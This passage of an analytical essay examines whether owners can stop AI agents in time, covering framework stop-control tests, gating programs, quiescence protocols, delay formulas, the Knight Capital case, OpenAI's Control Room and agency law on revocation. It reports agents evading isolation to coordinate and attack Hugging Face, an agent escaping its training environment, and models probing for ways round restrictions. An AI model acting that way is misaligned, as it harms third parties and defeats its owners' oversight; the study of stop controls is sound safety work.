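The protocols probably couldn't promise much more. Zhu and Wang defend the design on the grounds that remote work may already have passed a point of no return when the request arrives. A seller can usually discard an order that the agent has only proposed, but once the seller accepts it, the order may be in a queue that survives a restart. Later still, the cancellation may arrive just as the purchase is being completed. A roaster, for example, can't truthfully promise to cancel any order on request, because it may already have started roasting the beans.

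Cancellation can also be partial inside a single program. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that passes a cancellation on to the tools that support cancellation, so other tools may keep running. The software also records each cancelled action in the conversation, with an instruction to the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. This addresses a weakness of cancel-all controls, which is that an agent that is still running may order the goods again, but it too relies on the model following an instruction.

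### What an owner expects of a stop

Developers usually build agents on a *framework*, a library that runs the model, its tools and the controls for pausing or cancelling them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls do what their names suggest. The test used four clauses, one for each kind of stop:

- **Approval:** while a run is paused for a person's decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
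- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never happens.
- **Resumption:** each action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the person sees that the run has stopped, no further action from it takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan derives the clauses from the controls' names, the frameworks' documentation and the advice developers receive. He describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get.

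Khan wrote small programs to test six agent frameworks. The programs contained no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. The frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None of them met the whole contract.

| Clause | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and rejection | An action went through during the pause, so rejecting it had no effect | All except CrewAI, which has no approval step before an action |
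| Resumption | An action from before the pause happened twice | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| Cancellation | An action took effect after the caller saw the run as cancelled | All six, in at least one configuration |
| Timeout | An action took effect after the reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The approval failure arises because frameworks run several branches of a task at once, and a pause suspends only the branch that asked for it. Suppose the cafés' agent plans a single step in which one branch asks a manager to approve a new espresso machine and another pays the deposit. The manager assumes the purchase is waiting for an answer, but the deposit goes out while the question is still on the screen. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause went through, while none of the 331 parallel actions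 scheduled for later steps did. A manager can't prevent this by answering faster, because the framework can't accept an answer until the whole step has finished.

Whether a cancellation worked depended on details that an owner would never see. In several of the Python frameworks, a tool written in one common style stopped cleanly, while the same tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the cancellation. The results for timeouts varied more. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools that it could not interrupt, while CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had gone through. These differences suggest that developers could avoid many of the failures.

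Khan then connected real models to LangGraph and ran each of three tasks 100 times with each of four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action went through during the approval pause. Of these, 133 were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a DeepSeek model had none. The action went through every time a model put it in the same step as another tool call. This is close to what the earlier results predict, since the test workflow always placed the action beside the pause. The live runs add an estimate of how often models produce a plan that triggers the fault.

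That estimate applies to tasks that Khan selected because they tended to trigger the problem. On tau-bench, an independent set of simulated customer-service tasks, models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained an action needing approval paired it with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. Khan concludes that the gap is latent in everyday use. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Placing an order and paying a deposit is a similar job.

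Users have also run into some of these failures in ordinary use. Khan found 13 public reports, including one of a LlamaIndex process that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None of the reports described an action that went through while the user was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from the tests.

### A gate outside the framework

As a repair, Khan built SoundGate, a small separate program that must release every action before it reaches the outside world. The agent's tools submit each action with an identifier for the run, an identifier for the action and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

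1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still run its branches in the wrong order, but SoundGate holds any action that should wait. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action went through during a pause. The check added about a millisecond to each action that changed something.

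The guarantee requires *complete mediation*, meaning that every action with an outside effect must pass through the gate. Developers can arrange this most simply by wrapping each tool in code that calls the gate first. If they forget one, its actions go through unchecked and without warning. Khan's stronger method uses the operating system to block all network connections except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, which is inconvenient but safe. Actions that need no network, such as changing a file that another program reads, require further restrictions.

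This kind of gate makes premise 1, that the owner's stop works, much more plausible for actions that have not yet left the owner's systems. It cannot recall an action already under way, such as an order it has just released or a task the agent has handed to someone else's agent.

### Sub-agents that outlive the agent above them

Sub-agents can keep running after the agent above them ends, so OpenClaw's "/stop" command also stops any that the current run started. Its reply includes the number stopped, which lets an owner who expected three and sees two look for the third.

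*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that face anyone who builds the software around a model. One is how to make a stop "true everywhere", meaning that no part of the system should start another tool or send the model another request after the stop. Joshi scored Crewroom, the author's own program, against the list, and it failed that item.

Even a stop that reaches every sub-agent on a list may come too late if one agent's mistake has already spread. Zhan and colleagues studied this in a smart home, where a planning agent wrote a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant, which answered questions and controlled a desk lamp, read the schedule, but a separate automation agent that ran two other devices did not. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

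With no intervention, 13 wrong lamp commands per run went through after the alarm. Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Shutting down the whole team protected the lamp but left the household without an assistant, and blocking every device also disabled the automation agent. Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent has read what. In its more selective setting, it traced the bad schedule to the assistant and withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. No wrong lamp commands followed, and the automation agent kept working. The assistant kept answering questions, but its answers still drew on the corrupted schedule.

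The experiments show a weakness in cancel-all controls, which only stop actions that agents have already issued. When the alarm came, 76 harmful actions could still be prevented, but agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would come later, from agents that were still working normally on bad information. If the cafés' main agent had passed a wrong stock count to its packaging sub-agent, cancelling every open order would not stop the sub-agent from using that count to order boxes afterwards.

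Airlock also has to work out which stop commands can arrive in time. It counts a command as useful only if

*time now + planning allowance + delay in reaching the agent's computer < time the action takes effect*

By default, the planning allowance is 50 milliseconds and the delay is 400 milliseconds. In the smart home, the first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, which left plenty of time. An agent that buys something within half a second of reading a price would leave almost no time.

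Stopping one group of agents may not prevent the next group from repeating its behavior. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

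Airlock needs its own software on every computer involved, and a café company is unlikely to be able to install it at a haulage firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that an organisation can control the whole system only while it governs every agent in it. Once several organisations put agents into a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone. To stop a sub-agent's work at another company, the owner needs that company's cooperation and some way to tell whether the stop succeeded.

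### Proving that nothing more can happen

Zhu and Wang propose such a test. They call an owner's authority *quiescent* when it can no longer cause new effects and the owner has an account of everything it caused before the cut-off. Other authority may still be active, so the hotel's deliveries can continue while the café company's authority is quiescent.

The order for 200 kilos of beans, which the café company's stop did not cancel, shows what the test requires. The message that turns the reservation into an order is still in the roaster's queue, where a *worker* (a program that processes the queue) can pick it up. Zhu and Wang's protocol would handle this case in four steps.

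First, the company retires its current authority in a central record. After this step, called the *cut*, nobody can issue new permissions based on the old authority. The cut alone doesn't stop the order, because the message is already in the queue.

Next, the roaster's system puts up a *fence* at the point where it turns reservations into binding orders, and from then on it rejects any order that depends on the retired authority. If the worker picks up the message a second later, the order fails.

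The roaster then accounts for everything left over from the old authority, including the reservation, the message and any jobs in its delivery scheduler. It can close an item, record that the item took effect before the fence, or move it to another authority that independently covers it. The hotel's deliveries stay in the scheduler because the hotel authorised them, but its permission doesn't justify keeping the cafés' deliveries there.

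Finally, the protocol matches every message one company sent with a message another received. Without this step, an order in transit could go unnoticed even if both companies reported accurately. The café company might report an empty outgoing queue just before sending an order, and the roaster might report an empty incoming queue just before accepting it.

The owner then gets one of three verdicts:

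- **Quiescent:** every company involved has put up its fence and accounted for its part, and the messages match.
- **Not quiescent:** there is sound evidence that something is still live, such as the message in the roaster's queue.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the roaster has not replied.

Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a quiescent one. This improves on the usual practice of treating silence as success, because an owner who sees "indeterminate" knows to telephone the roaster.

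Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 scripted cases, and all came out as predicted. The late action went through when they only cancelled the task or made the cut without a fence. The system refused it when they used both the cut and the fence, including after a restart. The tests involved no outside companies, so they support the protocol's logic but are little evidence of whether businesses would adopt it.

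Adoption is probably the greater obstacle. A seller can never contribute to a verdict of quiescent if it offers no way to query an order, no fence, no expiry date and no final receipt. If the agent had dealt with just one such seller among the cafés' forty, the whole result would be indeterminate. Reservations that expire would help too, since an expiry date can eventually settle an order's status without any action by the seller. For now, premise 1 is much safer for an agent whose actions all stay within its owner's systems than for one that places orders with other companies.

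Committed effects, including irreversible ones, remain in place even when the verdict is quiescent. If the worker picked up the message a second before the fence went up, the company has still bought 200 kilos of beans, even though the order counts as properly accounted for.

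## Noticing trouble and reaching the stop in time

A stop that works perfectly does nothing until the owner uses it. The argument's second premise is that the owner learns of trouble and reaches the stop in time. The owners in this section are all at work, want their agents to behave and are willing to stop them. If these owners are often late, the second premise is doubtful even without thieves or absent owners.

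### Four delays

Suppose the cafés' purchasing agent misreads a stock count at 9:00 and starts ordering cups that nobody needs. A manager notices the confirmations at 9:40. She spends 15 minutes calling the cafés to ask whether anyone wanted cups, then 5 minutes finding the contractor's control panel and logging in. She presses "stop" at 10:00, and the agent's process ends a minute later. The total delay is 61 minutes, with 40 for noticing, 15 for deciding, 5 for reaching the control and 1 for the stop to take effect.

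A simple formula gives the cost of the delay:

*harm before the stop = rate of action × harm per action × total delay + harm from in-flight actions*

If the agent places a £60 order every ten minutes, it spends about £366 before it stops, plus the cost of any order still in a seller's queue. The formula treats every action as equally harmful, which is only roughly true. The company may be able to return the first few boxes of cups, but the hundredth order might empty its account.

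Financial regulators have worried about this sum for a long time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, published a much faster example when it adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Trading programs could by then send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC (2010) imagined a faulty one that kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 each, while its owner took two minutes to notice:

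*1,000 orders a second × $6,000 an order × 120 seconds = $720 million*

That is 120,000 orders in the two minutes it takes the firm just to notice the problem. If the firm took another 30 seconds to decide and press a button, the program would send $180 million more in orders. These figures are the value of the orders, not the firm's loss, since some orders might never trade and the firm could resell shares it had bought.

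The same delay therefore means very different things for different agents. The table compares the cafés' agent and the SEC's trading program with the agent from earlier that buys a $40 advertising slot every 5 seconds:

| Agent | Spent in 10 seconds | In 2 minutes | In 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés' purchasing agent | £60 at most | £60 at most | £360 |
| Advertising agent | $80 | $960 | $28,800 |
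| SEC's trading program | $60 million | $720 million | $21.6 billion |

An owner can also turn the formula round to find out how quick a stop has to be:

*longest tolerable delay = (tolerable harm − harm from in-flight actions) ÷ (rate of action × harm per action)*

Leaving in-flight actions aside, a café company that can tolerate wasting £600 has 100 minutes to stop its agent, while an advertiser that can tolerate wasting $600 has 75 seconds. A trading firm that can tolerate $60 million of unwanted orders has 10 seconds, which is barely enough time for a person to read a warning. If the in-flight actions alone would do more harm than the owner can tolerate, no stop is quick enough. Premise 2 is plausible for the café company but very implausible for the trading firm, unless something other than a person stops the agent.

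### What owners can see and reach

How long an owner takes to notice a fault depends partly on how often they look. If the advertiser checks once an hour and the fault could start at any moment, it goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, and the agent spends $14,400 in that time. Watching constantly would nearly eliminate this delay, but most people delegate a job so that they don't have to watch it.

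The controls owners get vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop option, though they carry out tasks on their own. On some business platforms, the owner could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

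Even when owners can stop an agent, they may not know that they need to. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no monitoring of usage, or notified users only when they reached a usage limit. Ten showed a detailed record of the agent's actions. Six of the business platforms let an event such as a new email start an agent, which then runs with nobody involved, so the owner may not even know it has started. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between the first instruction and the end of the task. Five of the 30 agents had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

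These counts describe products as of 31 December 2025, and some will have changed since. They are also based on documentation. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, nobody tested the controls, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Khan's tests of six agent frameworks showed that a documented stop may not work, and an agent may also have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention. The index is better evidence of what an ordinary buyer can find out before choosing an agent. For a third of these products, the buyer could not find clear instructions for stopping the agent.

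Developers who build their own agents get more technical alerts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes an automatic message sent to the company's software when OpenAI's monitoring flags a concern. The message contains only an identifier, so the software has to fetch the details, match them to a task in the company's own records, and then check what that task is doing. The alert may also report that OpenAI has paused the request, but according to the guide this "does not confirm that execution stopped". The guide also states that signing up for alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. A developer who assumed otherwise might see the alert, believe that the agent had already stopped, and do nothing.

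Reaching the control can take longer than it should, even for an expert like Summer Yue, who had to run to another computer to stop the agent that was deleting email.

### How sure should an owner be?

An owner who has seen something odd must decide whether to stop the agent now or look into it first. Stopping a healthy agent has a cost, and so does letting a faulty one run while somebody investigates. Let *p* be the probability that something is really wrong, *H* the harm the agent would do during the investigation, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Stopping at once is the better choice if

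*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the café manager needs an hour to find out about the cups, and a faulty agent would waste £360 in that time. If a needless halt costs only £40 in late deliveries, she should stop the agent as soon as she thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault. But if her platform can only stop all the company's agents together, including the one that schedules staff, a needless halt might cost £600. She should then wait until she is about 63% sure, so the crude control makes a sensible owner slower to stop the agent, even though the button works just as fast.

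This is a good reason for owners to want a way to pause a single agent with little disruption. It also suggests deciding beforehand when to use it, because people dealing with an alarm tend to want one more piece of evidence. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for training and testing its more capable models with tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't.

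The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the model running, which seems right when *H* could be very large. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Even under this rule, an owner who took the full hour to stop the advertising agent would lose $28,800, and the hour starts only when someone notices the concern, which may be long after the trouble began.

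### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a large US stockbroker that ran its own trading software with its own money at stake. The software contained no language model, but Knight was otherwise close to the ideal owner assumed in premise 2, because it was expert, was present, and had strong reason to act quickly.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly in the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. When the market opened on 1 August, some of the orders set off a defective function that Knight had left in the program for years. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that in 45 minutes the program sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded over 397 million shares, ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460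 million.

The program sent an average of nearly 1,500 orders a second, faster than the SEC's invented example from two years earlier. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of delay. It probably did not build up evenly, because part of it depended on what the unwanted shares were worth when Knight got rid of them. Even so, on any reasonable estimate, stopping the program ten minutes sooner would have saved Knight far more than the $12 million penalty it later agreed to pay.

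Knight could have found the fault before it cost anything. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that identified an error and named the program involved. Knight did not act on them that day, perhaps because the firm had not designed them as alerts. The information reached the owner in time, but in a form that prompted no one to act, which is not enough to satisfy premise 2.

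The SEC also found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures to guide its staff through a serious technical incident. Without them, staff have to work out what is wrong, who may halt trading and how, all while orders are still going out. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 went wrong at different stages. In July, the company was slow to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19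 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible.

The alert came eleven days after the main attack began and six days after its peak. By then, even an instant stop by OpenAI could not have prevented the worst of the harm. Hugging Face knew about the attack at least three days before the alert, which is some evidence that the people an agent harms may notice trouble before its owner does. A power to stop the agents would have helped Hugging Face only if the company could also find out who owned them.

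On 20 September, OpenAI noticed quickly and then took hours to act. An agent in a training run got access to an outside chatbot, which it should not have been able to reach, and began sending it questions. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, sets out the timeline that the company published:

| Time after the agent's first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
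| About 12 minutes | Monitoring raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Noticing the problem took 12 minutes, less than a tenth of the total delay. A stop that worked when the staff member acknowledged the alert would have saved almost two and a half hours. If staff had applied the 30-minute rule and had a working control, the run would have ended about two hours sooner. Expecting an automatic stop may even have made things worse, since people have less reason to hurry when they believe a machine is handling the problem.

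After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models for the second time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI and Knight are not typical owners, and both cases are well known because they went badly. Incidents that an owner stopped in two minutes rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often owners are late. They do show that expert owners can be late too. OpenAI needed two and a half hours with its own monitoring, engineers and machines, so a café company with a contractor on the phone is unlikely to be reliably faster.

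### A faster stop

By November 2026, OpenAI had built a central system for stopping work on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI stops a job. Monitoring models examine the model's reasoning and actions in each job. When they find a likely problem, they either alert staff or pause the job, depending on how serious it looks. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request. The 35-second delay arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, so it can briefly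 use one that is out of date. A seller that checks access tokens locally has the same weakness, but there the outdated permission lasts much longer. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The system also *fails closed*. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. This deals with failures like the one in September, when an automatic stop silently did nothing. But it also means a fault in Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it, which a laboratory can tolerate more easily than a hospital could.

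If staff had used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the total delay would have been about 16 minutes. Most of that would have been the time the monitoring took to detect the problem, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person decides to act or a monitor triggers the stop. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program the agent has already launched may keep running.

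Few owners control the software that runs their agent's model, as OpenAI does. The café company, for example, rents its model from a supplier. Its contractor could still copy the idea on a small scale by passing every request to the model through a short program that first checks a list of stopped jobs. This would suit an agent that buys coffee, but in 35 seconds the SEC's trading program could send 35,000 more orders, worth $210 million.

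### Limits set in advance

Owners don't need to react quickly if they set limits beforehand. The café company can tell its software to refuse any order that would take the day's spending above £1,000. The limit applies when the agent acts, so nobody has to notice a problem, decide what to do or find a button. The SEC similarly observed that, in its own example, checks before each trade could block the unwanted orders before they reached an exchange. A $10 million cap would have stopped that program after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds.

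Such a limit is still the owner's stop, only exercised early. If the software counts every order before releasing it, the cap covers in-flight actions too, and the total delay drops out of the formula:

*harm before the stop ≤ the cap*

Some limits would also have caught Knight's fault. The SEC criticised the firm for having no adequate control at the last point before its orders went out, such as one that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. If Knight had allowed 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, the program would have had to stop by its 21,200th order, which it would have reached in about 14 seconds at its average speed.

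This reply largely rescues premise 2 for agents whose harm is easy to count and whose actions all pass through one gate. It does less for other agents, and even a spending limit has to be in the right place. Knight had financial limits, but the SEC found that they could not prevent orders that exceeded firm-wide thresholds, and that Knight had not linked the account receiving the unwanted shares to the automated controls on its overall exposure. The firm had also reviewed its controls, but the review mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It paid too little attention to what would happen if the program itself went wrong. An owner who relies on limits should test them by trying to break them, and should keep a manual stop in case one fails.

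A cap also has to leave room for the busiest legitimate week. If the cafés normally spend £5,000 a week but need £9,000 in the week of a festival, a permanent cap of £9,000 lets a faulty agent waste £4,000 in any ordinary week. The company could raise the cap only for festivals, but somebody has to remember to raise it beforehand and lower it afterwards. If they forget to raise it, the cap will stop an agent that is working properly during the festival, when the company needs it most.

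Limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the software rejects any coffee order priced more than 2% above the last one. A seller's flattering product descriptions could nudge the agent towards more expensive beans. If the agent then raised the price by 2% every week, every order would pass, and the cafés would be paying 2.8 times as much after a year. A fixed maximum price would catch this, but the company would have to foresee the problem to set one, and it would also have to foresee each of the other ways an agent can drift.

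Much of the harm an agent can do doesn't show up in a count of money spent or orders placed. An agent can delete an inbox, tell a seller the highest price the company would pay, or send the landlord a rude message without spending any money. An owner can cap some of these actions, for instance at 20 deletions an hour, but the software cannot easily distinguish 20 useless emails from 20 important ones.

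Capable agents may also look for a way round a limit. OpenAI has reported that when one of its newer models met a restriction, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the closed environment it was meant to work in, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. With an agent that keeps trying, a refusal may be the start of the trouble, so the software that enforces the limit should alert the owner whenever it refuses the agent repeatedly. The owner then has to notice the alert, decide what it means and reach the stop, and each step adds delay.

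A quick stop or a cap on the number of actions is little help when a single action could do serious harm. The owner can instead require approval for that kind of action. A slow decision then delays the work but does no damage, provided the framework really does hold the action back. But the owner has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. If the owner isn't sure and requires approval for everything, an agent working overnight can't buy anything until the owner approves it in the morning.

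## What revoking an agent's authority does in law

An owner can revoke an agent's authority and still owe money for something the agent orders ten minutes later. For human agents, agency law determines whether the money is owed. That law grew out of disputes about buyers, brokers and clerks who carried on after their employers had told them to stop. Software is not a legal agent under present law, because a legal agent has to be a person, but the rules for human agents are still the best starting point, since they deal with the same problem.

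### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and US courts often follow its Restatements even though they are not statutes.

An agent has *actual authority* to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to take it. An agent has *apparent authority* if a seller reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did, not only to the agent's own assurances.

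A principal can end actual authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Actual authority can also end without any message, if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to the action. A human buyer who hears that the principal's cafés have closed for good should stop ordering milk for them, but a purchasing program may never receive that information.

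Ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until a seller can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Apparent authority can therefore end at different times for different sellers. If the café company phones the dairy at noon and the roaster at two o'clock to say that it has revoked the agent's authority, the roaster may be entitled to rely on the agent for two hours longer than the dairy.

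### An order at 12:10

Suppose first that the cafés' buyer is a person called Sam, who has ordered beans from the roaster every week for a year, and that the company has always paid. At noon the company tells Sam to stop buying. At 12:10 Sam orders 200 kilos from the roaster, which doesn't know about the instruction.

The order binds the company even though Sam had no actual authority after noon. A year of paid orders gave the roaster good reason to think Sam still had authority, and the company had done nothing to correct that belief. The company can try to recover its loss from Sam, who had a duty to stay within the authority the company gave. If Sam had not seen the message until 12:15, Sam would still have had actual authority at 12:10, and the company would owe the money on that basis.

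A seller who has never dealt with the company is in a weaker position. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a man emailed the railway company CSX about buying old railcars for scrap. His email address ended in the name of another firm, Recovery Express. He took the railcars away, his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. The court ruled against CSX. Recovery Express had given the man the address, but even a night watchman may have a company email address, so it shows only some connection with the firm, not authority to buy on its behalf.

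Because a signed AP2 mandate comes from the company, it is probably very good evidence of an AI agent's apparent authority until it expires, and much better evidence than an email address. Leaving an unexpired mandate in circulation after a revocation is therefore dangerous. Short expiry dates reduce the owner's legal exposure as well as the technical risk.

Private limits on an agent's authority give the owner little protection. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott also discusses, a record company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. The agent hired them on the usual unconditional terms, and the court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. The café company's £20,000 monthly limit would give it equally little protection against a seller who couldn't see it.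 But if the limit is in the mandate that the seller checks, the seller can hardly claim it believed the agent could exceed the limit.

### The agent as the owner's tool

DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), explains that these rules do not apply directly to software because both the principal and the agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties, as people, companies and governments can. A program can do neither, so agency law treats it as an *instrumentality* of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

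US legislation on electronic transactions takes the same approach. Nearly every state, though not New York, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a machine and its user's tool. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (UETA, quoted in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* confirms that UETA applies to purchases by today's AI agents. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

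If the cafés' agent is a tool, the order at 12:10 is the company's own order, sent by a machine that the company had failed to switch off. The company had changed its mind by then, but contract law generally depends on what people communicate, not what they privately intend. The roaster received a normal order from the usual account, so the company would probably have to pay, just as it would for Sam's order.

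The tool view does change what an owner should do. Telling Sam to stop ends Sam's actual authority, but telling a program to stop has no legal effect on this view, so the owner has to make the order fail or warn the seller. The company also has nobody like Sam to sue. It might have a claim against the contractor that runs the agent, but that would depend largely on their contract.

This view may also leave owners more exposed to liability when software malfunctions. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic", meaning some business of the employee's own. DeMott rejects comparing a malfunctioning program to an employee on a frolic, even when the program fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

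TinyFish, an AI company, describes a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters that opposed so strict a rule. It proposed to treat a program's operations as its user's acts, but to let the user plead lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking or "unpredictable operation" as a defence. An owner who had already revoked the agent's authority could at least have argued lack of authority.

An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and argues that the law should recognise sophisticated programs as legal agents. Courts could then apply the whole of agency law, which already balances the interests of principals and third parties. This would help owners most when an agent does something bizarre. If the cafés' agent ordered 40 tonnes of flour, the company could argue that the mill should have doubted the agent's authority. It would help much less with the order at 12:10, because the roaster had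 no reason to doubt that authority and the company would have to pay whether or not the law recognised the program as a legal agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls responsibility for AI agents unsettled in the United States, but does not expect the law to treat them as independent legal actors.

### Would a public revocation list change the answer?

Suppose that at 12:01 the company adds its agent to a public list of revoked agents. Any seller can check the list in a fraction of a second, but the roaster accepts the order at 12:10 without checking.

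Publishing the revocation doesn't automatically give the roaster notice of it, because the roaster may never have heard of the list. But the list can still affect what a seller may reasonably believe. If a check is quick and cheap, and most sellers in the trade make one, a seller who skips it has a weaker claim that it reasonably relied on the agent. The size of the order probably matters too, since a seller has more reason to check before shipping £5,000 of coffee than £5 of sugar.

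The table gives the predicted result of that test for several versions of the case. A court might disagree about the results in the middle.

| What the roaster knew or could have checked | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| No list exists, and nobody has told the roaster | The company |
| The agent is on a list that few sellers use | The company |
| The mandate links to the list, and most sellers check it | The roaster |
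| The roaster checked a copy of the list from 11:55 | The company, if sellers normally use copies that old |
| The roaster had agreed by contract to check the live list | The roaster |
| The company telephoned the roaster at 12:05 | The roaster |

Legislation could make the legal position more certain. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would let people appoint registered software agents to act for them on large online platforms. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would have to ensure that users can revoke an agent's authorisation and tell a platform they have done so. The platform could then refuse the agent. The duty to give agents access would apply to large platforms whether or not they had signed an agreement with the user or the agent's supplier.

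The bill would leave the 12:10 problem open. A platform would be allowed to refuse a revoked agent, but the bill's summary includes no duty to do so and no rule about who pays if the platform accepts an order anyway. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user. The bill also gives the right to individuals and places the access duties on large platforms, so it wouldn't help the café company in its dealings with a local roaster. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal for delegation rights, an agent that ignores a revocation similarly loses its protection against being shut out by a platform.

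### Death, incapacity and powers an owner cannot revoke

A human agent keeps actual authority after the principal dies until the agent has notice of the death. If a baker who runs a shop as a sole proprietor dies at noon, and an assistant who is unaware of the death orders flour at 12:10, the assistant still has actual authority and the baker's estate owes the money. If the mill already knew of the death, it could not hold the estate to the order. The Restatement's rule for companies does not mention notice. A company's agents lose their actual authority when the company ceases to exist or starts a process that will end its existence, unless other law provides otherwise.

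Incapacity ends an agent's authority in much the same way as an individual's death. If the baker falls into a coma, the assistant's authority ends only when the assistant has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has declared it. Apparent authority can continue even then. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his behalf. He became insane, she kept buying, and he had to pay because nobody had told the trader.

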